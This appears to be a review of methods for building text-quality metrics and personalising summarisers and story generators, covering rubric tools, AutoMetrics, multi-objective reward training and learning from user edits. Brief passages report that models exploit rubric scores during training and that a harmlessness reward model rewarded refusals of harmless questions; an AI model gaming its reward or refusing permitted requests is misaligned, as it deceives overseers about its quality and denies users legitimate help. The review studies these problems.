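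In one experiment, 36 people designed rubrics for advertising copy and public speaking. Those using the full tool could ask why their rubric had received its score and see an improved version. Their rubrics averaged 86 out of 100, compared with 80 for people who saw only scores on each criterion and 78 for those who got general comments. The tool's advice and the scoring used the same rubric of rubrics, so the higher scores partly show that people followed the advice. A judge without that rubric also scored their work higher, averaging 83 against 77 for each of the other groups. Nobody checked whether the higher-scoring rubrics led to better judgements of writing.

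Six other people wrote a rubric, applied it to a text and then revised it about twice on average. They chose some of the genres themselves, including science fiction and paper abstracts. One noticed that a criterion for organisation was also making the model correct grammar, and narrowed it to structure. Another said that using a rubric immediately exposed its flaws, but found it exhausting to judge the rubric and the text at the same time.

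Bai and colleagues also compared the model's grades with those of two English tutors on 96 revised student essays. Agreement on the total score was high, with a weighted kappa of 0.88, but on content it was only 0.53, so a writer who cares most about content can't rely on the agreement for the total score.

A total also depends on which qualities the rubric counts. In *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026), three students of Korean language and literature graded six student essays and 24 AI essays on a 100-point rubric. The AI essays had higher totals because they did better on form and organisation. The student essays had the highest or joint-highest averages for creativity and natural Korean phrasing, although the graders agreed only weakly on those criteria. The total would have misled someone who valued a natural voice above all. Reporting each criterion separately is safer,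 particularly if readers would weight them differently.

### Working back from ratings

Some developers have ratings but no criteria, because their users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down without explaining why. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a four-step method for inferring criteria from such ratings.

AutoMetrics first uses a language model to generate candidate criteria from the task description and rated examples. By default, this produces 17 judges. Ten apply a single criterion, five apply a full rubric, and the other two use selected examples or an optimised prompt. AutoMetrics then retrieves the 30 most relevant metrics from these judges and a bank of 48 published metrics, using a "metric card" that describes what each metric measures and where it fails.

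The third step weights the metrics by regression. AutoMetrics puts all the scores on a common scale and gives each metric a weight proportional to how closely its scores follow people's ratings:

$$w_j \propto \sum_i x_{ij}\,(y_i - \bar{y})$$

Here *x<sub>ij</sub>* is metric *j*'s standardised score for output *i*, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the human rating and *ȳ* is the average rating. AutoMetrics keeps the five metrics with the largest weights and fits the regression again. Finally, it produces a report that lists the metrics, their weights and how well they agree with human ratings.

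Partial least squares weights each metric in proportion to its correlation with the ratings, so three metrics with correlations of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1 would get 50%, 37.5% and 12.5% of the weight. The method works even when there are nearly as many metrics as ratings, but it doesn't reduce the weight of duplicates. If a fourth metric repeated the second in other words, the two would together get 55% of the weight. Developers should therefore check the report for near-identical criteria.

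Ryan and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well a metric agrees with people. It is the share of pairs that the metric and the people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Without ties, a τ of 0.3 means they rank 65% of pairs in the same order. The table compares AutoMetrics with an ordinary LLM judge that received the original instructions for human raters.

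| Task | AutoMetrics, Qwen3 | Judge, Qwen3 | AutoMetrics, GPT-4o-mini | Judge, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Product descriptions | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Code edits | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Travel plans | 0.37 | 0.28 | −0.03 | 0.20 |

AutoMetrics beat the judge in nine of the ten comparisons, but often not by much. Even on product descriptions, its best case, the margins of error for the two Qwen3 figures overlap (0.38 ± 0.05 and 0.27 ± 0.13). On travel plans with GPT-4o-mini, its ranking was no better than chance. It had only 37 rated plans to learn from, whereas performance levelled off at about 80 ratings in the three tasks with enough data to test this.

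None of the five main tasks involves fiction or summarising. Sentence simplification is the closest to summarising because it also rewrites an existing text. Developers who write or summarise with a model would therefore have to test whether the method works for them.

A larger worry is that some of the chosen metrics may match the ratings only by luck. If all 30 candidates were useless and independent, there would still be a 79% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% significance test. Published metrics seem especially prone to chance matches when there are few ratings. In a development test on travel plans, AutoMetrics reached 0.43 with only the judges it had generated and 0.33 with the published metrics added. It now leaves out published metrics by default when there are fewer than 80 ratings.

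When Ryan and colleagues applied AutoMetrics to an airline assistant, two of the five metrics it selected had negative weights, meaning the assistant did worse when it met those criteria. AutoMetrics discarded them automatically. The 200 training examples came from only 25 tasks, and the researchers warn that metrics from such a narrow source can reflect quirks of the data. They recommend that someone who knows the field remove implausible metrics. The report AutoMetrics generates also includes a warning when the agreement with people is not statistically significant.

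### What criteria miss in fiction

Stories are a harder test for this approach. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) used AutoMetrics and three other methods to find criteria for 42 tasks, including predicting which stories on r/WritingPrompts get the most upvotes. The most predictive criteria for those stories included rhythm that works when read aloud and deliberate contrasts of image and tone.

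The researchers trained one model to predict upvotes from scores on the stated criteria alone, and another that also read the stories. Given a popular and an unpopular story, the first model ranked the popular one higher about 67% of the time, and the second 79%. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the criteria accounted for 57% of the second model's improvement over guessing. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised accuracy only from 61% to 67%, and the researchers estimate that more criteria would add almost nothing.

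Some of the remainder comes from signals unrelated to quality rather than from taste. The second model also picked up these signals, and removing them lowered its accuracy by about five points. Spangher and colleagues estimate that the criteria missed 34% to 43% of preference. For "best of" lists chosen by experts, the criteria captured everything the second model could predict.

The two models also chose different AI-written stories. The model with only criteria favoured rising action, payoff and dialogue, while the other favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Spangher and colleagues have not yet used either model to train another to write stories.

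These results concern the shared taste of a crowd, and a single novelist might describe their own taste more completely. But anyone building a metric for fiction should probably ask readers which story they prefer overall, as well as how the stories rate on each criterion. If readers' overall preferences often disagree with their ratings, the list of criteria is incomplete.

### Testing the finished metric

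The first test is whether the metric agrees with ratings that weren't used to build it. The charity should set aside some of its grades before writing any checks, and use them only once the checks are final. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that agreement between several model judges is no substitute, because judges can agree with one another while moving away from human judgement. Ryan and colleagues found that metrics built with one language model worked less well with another, so a developer who changes the judge needs to repeat this test.

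The next test is whether the score falls when someone damages the text. For *N* outputs, sensitivity is the share whose score goes down:

$$\text{Sensitivity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[s_i^{\text{worse}} < s_i^{\text{original}}\right]$$

AutoMetrics passed this test in 81% to 98% of cases, depending on the task. In those cases, a language model chose how to damage the outputs. The charity could do better by deliberately introducing the mistakes it fears most, such as removing a deadline, changing the rent or swapping the tenant and landlord.

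A score should also stay about the same when the wording changes but the quality doesn't. Stability measures this on a scale where scores run from 0 to 1:

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \left|s_i^{\text{original}} - s_i^{\text{reworded}}\right|$$

If three harmless rewordings change the scores by 0.02, 0.05 and 0.11, stability is 0.94. A metric that gave every text the same score would have perfect stability and zero sensitivity, so neither figure is useful alone. Stability is harder to test for fiction, because replacing a word with a synonym can spoil a sentence.

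A developer can also test an LLM judge by reversing the criterion and checking whether the verdict changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this for 1,000 health conversations, keeping the answers the same. The verdict flipped in only 17% of cases in one set and 32% in another. A correct verdict would not always flip, since an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". Still, such low rates suggest that the criterion often had little effect on the verdict. The charity could try this test with criteria that have a clear opposite, such as "gives the deadline" and "leaves out the deadline".

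People's standards can change between rounds of rating too, which may look like a change in the model. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) corrects for this by having people rate the same control ideas in both rounds. If someone's ratings of the controls rise by half a point, the researchers subtract half a point from that person's second-round ratings of the AI's ideas. The same correction would work for summaries or stories.

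Models learn to exploit rubric scores in training, so the last test of a metric comes after a developer has used it to improve a model. Ryan and colleagues could check for this on the airline assistant because they knew whether each task had succeeded. Optimising the assistant's prompts with AutoMetrics raised its success rate from 60% to 72%, compared with 68% when they optimised for success directly. The gain from 60% to 72% is larger than the margin of error, but the difference between 72% and 68% is not.

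Writing has no such record of success, so people have to read the new outputs. In the charity's example, 20 good summaries and 4 bad ones passed the revised checks, so filtering would reduce the share of bad summaries from 40% to 17%. If the charity then adjusted its prompt until every summary passed, the checks would miss any bad ones that remained. The pass rate would be 100% however many there were, so the caseworker would have to grade a fresh sample to find them.

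## How can one model serve people who weigh qualities differently?

Suppose that 60% of a summariser's readers want brevity and 40% want detail. They rate three summaries of the same report from 1 to 10, with these invented results:

| Summary | Readers who want brevity (60%) | Readers who want detail (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Medium | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Long | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

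A policy trained on the average rating would write medium summaries, which are nobody's first choice. If both groups rated the medium summary 6 instead, the short one would have the highest average. A policy trained on votes would write short summaries either way, because the short summary beats each of the others by 60 to 40.

Training on votes also exaggerates the majority's lead. A Bradley-Terry reward model that reproduces the 60% vote for the short summary gives it about 0.405 more reward than the long one. With a KL coefficient of 0.05, the ideal policy multiplies the short summary's relative odds by *e*^8.1, or about 3,300. If the original model wrote both kinds equally often, the trained one would write a long summary about once in 3,300 requests, although 40% of readers prefer the long one.

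### One reward for each quality

A developer can train a separate reward model for each quality and let the user choose the weights:

$$r = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2, \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1$$

Here *r*<sub>1</sub> might score brevity and *r*<sub>2</sub> coverage. Before weighting and adding the scores, the developer needs to put them on a common scale, or the one that varies most between drafts will dominate the sum. The developer then trains a policy on the weighted sum as on any other reward.

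A weighted sum also rules out some compromises. If the two rewards are the two groups' ratings in the table, and both groups rate the medium summary 5, then either the short or the long summary scores at least 5.5 under any weighting. No weighting therefore selects the medium summary, although it is the only one that neither group hates.

The main drawback is that every new weighting needs its own training run. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) needed 102 hours on a graphics processor (GPU) to train policies for eleven weightings of harmlessness and helpfulness in a chat assistant.

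### Averaging models instead of rewards

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, train one policy on the reward for each quality, then average the policies' parameters using the user's weights. For example, if a parameter is 0.10 in the brevity policy and 0.20 in the coverage policy, a user who weights brevity at 70% and coverage at 30% gets a model in which it is 0.13. Users can change their weights without further training.

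Averaging the parameters of two neural networks often produces a network that performs poorly. According to Rame and colleagues, averaging works here because the policies start from the same pretrained model and their parameters stay close together during fine-tuning.

They tested this on news articles and Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, using one reward for completeness and one for factuality. For each method they plotted the two scores under different weights and measured the area between the resulting curve and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. On news, soups scored 0.367 and separate training runs on weighted sums scored 0.340. On Reddit, the scores were 1.176 and 1.186. By the reward models' scores, two training runs did almost as well as a whole series, but no people judged the summaries.

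### Predicting the weights from the prompt

Users often can't say how a particular request should balance several qualities. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, therefore train a small network to predict the weights from the prompt. Its training examples come from an existing set of preference pairs. Every reward model scores the answer that people preferred, and a formula turns the scores into target weights:

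$$w_k = \frac{e^{r_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

τ controls how strongly the highest score dominates. With τ at 1, an answer that scores 2 on coverage and 1 on faithfulness gives coverage a weight of 0.73 and faithfulness a weight of 0.27.

But a high score on a quality doesn't show that people cared about it. Most summaries of a short, simple post may be faithful, so the network could learn that faithfulness matters most for such posts. The difference in scores between the preferred and rejected answers would be better evidence, but the method doesn't use the rejected answer.

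The table gives the reward models' scores for summaries of Reddit posts when both qualities have equal weight. Rewards-in-Context is an earlier method that puts target scores in the prompt and fine-tunes the model on texts that received those scores. Preference Orchestrator puts weights in the prompt instead.

| Method | Summary quality | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the weighted sum | 0.78 | −0.66 |
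| Rewarded soup | 0.65 | −0.64 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.35 | −0.21 |
| Preference Orchestrator | 1.46 | −0.19 |

Rewards-in-Context already had most of the lead over soups, and Preference Orchestrator added only 0.11 and 0.02. These scores may also overstate how well both methods work. When Lee and colleagues rescored chat answers with reward models that weren't used in training, Rewards-in-Context's scores fell sharply.

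The predicted weights depend on the prompt and not on the person. Two readers who submit the same report get the same weights, so the method can't give one of them a short summary and the other a long one unless they ask for those lengths.

### Training for the worst-served weighting

A developer can also train one model to follow the weights given in its prompt, but must choose which weights to train it on. Training for the highest average score can lower the scores of a minority. If the minority's share is ε, a change that raises the majority's score by Δ and lowers the minority's by Δ raises the average by (1 − 2ε)Δ. With a minority of 40%, the average still rises by 0.2 when the minority's score falls by a full point.

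Lee and colleagues try to prevent this with a method called MAESTRO. Each prompt begins with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Before each update, the policy answers a few prompts under different weights, and the training program shifts its choice of weights towards those that brought the lowest scores. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\ \min_{\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{w \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}\left[J_w(\theta)\right]$$

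where θ stands for the policy's parameters and *J<sub>w</sub>* is its average reward under weights *w*. The Dirichlet distribution, Dir(α), is a standard way to draw random weights that add up to one, and α determines which weights are common. A fixed α is hard to choose. Of three fixed settings, the one that concentrated on even weights worked best for harmlessness and helpfulness but worst for humour and helpfulness.

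MAESTRO did well on chat answers. For harmlessness and helpfulness, its score under the worst-served weighting was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the next best method, and training took 9 GPU hours. Its results for Reddit summaries were much weaker. In the table, a larger trade-off area means that a method covers a wider range of good results. Bone Soups refines rewarded soups by training each of the models it combines on an uneven mixture of the rewards. Panacea, another single-model method, uses a fixed choice of weights during training.

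| Method | Trade-off area | Average score | Score under worst-served weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 0.92 | 0.33 | −0.27 |
| Bone Soups | 1.47 | 0.65 | −0.18 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 1.32 | 0.33 | −0.24 |
| Panacea | 0.79 | 0.67 | −0.62 |
| MAESTRO | 1.48 | 0.60 | −0.28 |

MAESTRO's lead in trade-off area is far smaller than the variation between its training runs. In the last column, which is closest to what the method trains for, it came fourth out of five.

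The choice of qualities probably explains much of this. The reward models for summary quality and faithfulness ranked 43.6% of pairs of summaries in the same order, close to the 50% expected from unrelated scores. For harmlessness and helpfulness the figure was 26%, which indicates a real conflict. When two qualities are nearly unrelated, a policy can often improve both at once, and the same summary suits almost any weighting. With a different reward model for summary quality, MAESTRO produced nearly identical summaries whatever the weights, and even separate training runs gave only slightly different results.

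Hardly anyone wants an unfaithful summary, so readers' tastes differ little on faithfulness. Brevity and detail conflict once a summary has no padding left to cut, but none of the three papers tested that pair. Before building anything, a developer can check whether two qualities conflict by scoring a few hundred outputs on both and counting how often the scores agree.

### Do the scores measure separate qualities?

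Weights are useful only if each score measures the quality it is named after. One of the harmlessness reward models in the MAESTRO experiments gave high scores to refusals of harmless questions, including one about the health benefits of yogurt, so a user who asked for more harmlessness would have got more refusals.

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well reward models distinguish harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The researchers froze each reward model and trained a simple classifier to predict people's ratings of an answer from the internal activations the model uses to calculate its reward. The harder version of their benchmark, MRMBench, has three labels per quality, such as incorrect, partially correct and correct, so random guessing is right a third of the time. The best reward model averaged 67.0%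 accuracy across the six qualities but only 51.5% on correctness, and no reward model ranked high on all six.

Scores on the easier version, with two labels per quality, are higher but less informative. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, probably because about nine in ten answers had the same label and the classifiers learned to give it every time.

The test used general chatbot answers, not summaries or stories. Activations can also contain information about a quality that the reward does not use. The results still seem to matter for training, because across ten reward models, a model's accuracy on a quality correlated at more than 0.8 with how well policies trained with that model did on that quality. A developer who wants adjustable weights should therefore collect ratings for each quality separately, rather than assume that a general reward model already separates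 them.

### Learning one person's taste from edits

People who use a model to draft text usually correct the draft, and their corrections show what they wanted. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a summariser could learn from such edits. GPT-4 wrote 200 summaries, and a second GPT-4 set-up edited them in place of a human user. This simulated user had a different hidden preference for each of five kinds of document. For example, it preferred summaries of Wikipedia pages as bullet points, film reviews as questions and answers, and news articles as playful stories for young children.

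After each substantial edit, a language model wrote a description of the user preference that would explain the edit. The system stored this description with an embedding of the document. For a new document, it found the five most similar earlier documents, merged their descriptions and added the result to the prompt. The table shows the total number of tokens the simulated user inserted, deleted or replaced.

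| What the summariser had to go on | Tokens edited |
|---|---|
| One description of taste for all documents | 57,915 |
| Nothing | 48,269 |
| Examples of past edits to similar documents | 38,560 |
| Descriptions of taste from similar documents | 32,974 |
| The true taste | 6,573 |

Learning a user's taste from similar documents closed 37% of the gap between having no information about that taste and being given the true one. Using a single description of the user's taste for all documents was worse than not learning at all, because a summariser that learned to use bullet points for one kind of document also uses them where the user wants a children's story.

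Seven people also compared the new method's summaries with the best alternative's in 15 pairs, and the majority preferred the new method's summary in 11 of them. This result could be luck, and the judges were choosing the better summary in general rather than the one that suited their own taste.

A written description of a user's preferences is convenient because the user can read and correct it. *Text as a Universal Interface for Transferable Personalization* (2026) trains a model to write such a description from a series of the user's choices between texts and to update it as new choices arrive.

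### How much can one person teach a model?

A model can learn more from edits through fine-tuning than through a description in a prompt, but fine-tuning needs far more edits. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 20,000 simulated edits to summaries. The training combined imitation of the edited versions with DPO, treating each edited version as preferred to the draft. The amount of editing, relative to the length of the draft, fell from 0.95 to 0.21, or to 0.36 when the simulated users in training corrected only some of what they disliked.

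Someone who edits ten summaries a day would need more than five years to edit 20,000, so fine-tuning on edits suits a company or a profession better than an individual.

Personal models of taste in fiction also have too few ratings from each reader. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) trains a separate model for each reader, using measured features of the stories that the reader has rated. For each pair of stories with different ratings, it subtracts one story's features from the other's and trains a classifier to predict from the difference which story the reader preferred. Many readers had rated only a few texts. Five rated stories give at most ten pairs, all derived from the same five ratings.

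*PREFINE* (2025) uses a reader's history to simulate that reader as a critic and to write a personal rubric for new stories. In its human evaluation, readers scored stories that different methods had written from the same premise, from 1 to 10, on how well each matched their taste. An LLM judge also scored the stories, but the readers' ratings are more trustworthy because earlier work on the same dataset had found only a moderate correlation between such judgements and people's own.

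Writing samples are another source. Fine-tuning on an author's complete works captured that author's style well, but most people haven't written that much, and how they write may differ from what they like to read. Examples of personal summaries are also scarce. *Diversity Augmentation of Dynamic User Preference Data for Boosting Personalized Text Summarizers* (2025) describes systems that train on substitutes, such as the user's reading history or the document's title.

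The best way to handle the shortage of data on each person is to estimate less about them. If a developer already has accurate reward models for brevity and coverage, it only needs to estimate one number for each reader, the share of the total weight that goes to brevity, with the rest going to coverage. Suppose summary A scores two points higher on brevity and summary B scores one point higher on coverage. A reader who picks B gives brevity a weight below one third, if the choice reflects only those two qualities. People choose inconsistently, so one comparison isn't enough, but a few dozen might be. This method fails if the reward models don't separate the qualities, or if the reader cares about something that none of them measures.

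### Weights that people can't state

Few people know whether they want detail to get 60% or 70% of the weight, and their criteria shift as they read outputs. A percentage also means little outside one system, because its effect depends on how the rewards are scaled. Training on the numbers people give would therefore create a false impression of precision.

A developer can show users results instead of asking them to assign a numerical weight to each quality. "Rewarded Soups" blends the same fine-tuned models in many proportions without further training, then picks the blend that does best on sample texts. A user could do the same by reading three or four versions of a summary and choosing one.

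Users sometimes seem to change their minds when only the situation has changed. The simulated user in the experiment by Gao and colleagues had fixed tastes for each kind of document, but they would have looked erratic to anyone who ignored that difference. Tastes may also really change, and *PREFER* (Roy, Capponi and Goyal, 2026) allows for this by updating a user's profile after every piece of feedback on a summary of product reviews. Its tests also used simulated feedback, so it is not yet known how well the system follows a real shopper's tastes.

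### Taste and need

A tenant who dreads bad news might keep deleting the paragraph about unpaid rent from summaries of the landlord's letters. A system that learned from those edits would soon leave unpaid rent out of the summaries, and the tenant would miss important information.

Even careful professionals' edits can teach a model to invent details. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) examined 30,000 consultations in which clinicians edited notes drafted by an AI product. They estimate that more than 45% of the edited notes contained at least one addition that the model's input did not support. These additions may well be true, since the clinician may have learned them from an examination or an unrecorded conversation, but a model trained to imitate them learns to add details it has no evidence for.

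The real notes are private, so the researchers built a public dataset from 5,821 hospital stays. GPT-5.5 edited drafts from three small models to match clinicians' summaries. Each small model then learned to imitate the edited versions of its own drafts. After this training, the models' summaries matched the clinicians' better but were less faithful to the records. For Qwen 2.5, the accuracy rating fell from 3.39 to 1.94 out of 5.

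Removing the unsupported edits before training largely solved the problem, and the model's summaries still matched the clinicians' better than they had before training. Nurse practitioners checked summaries of ten stays. For eight of them, the records supported the original model's summary better than the summary from the model trained on all the edits. The model trained on the filtered edits produced a summary at least as well supported as the original model's for nine of the ten.

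Personal taste was much harder to filter out. The automatic labels for whether an edit was personal or generally useful matched the experts' majority view on 13 of 25 edits, about the rate expected by chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of the 25. Removing the edits labelled as personal also reduced some of the gains, so some of those edits probably reflected good practice.

A developer can protect a reader's needs without deciding which edits are matters of taste. The developer can require every summary to be supported by the source and to include any deadline, and apply the reader's weights only to other qualities, such as length, tone and layout. The tenant could then have a short, gentle summary that still mentions the unpaid rent. To find out whether this works, the developer would have to ask the tenant what the letter requires, because readers' ratings of personalised medical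 summaries did not reflect how much they had understood.

Fiction has few requirements of this kind, but a profile built from past ratings could confine readers to the kinds of story they have already tried. A developer could occasionally offer a story from outside the profile. If the reader liked it, the developer would learn of a preference that ratings of familiar stories could not reveal.
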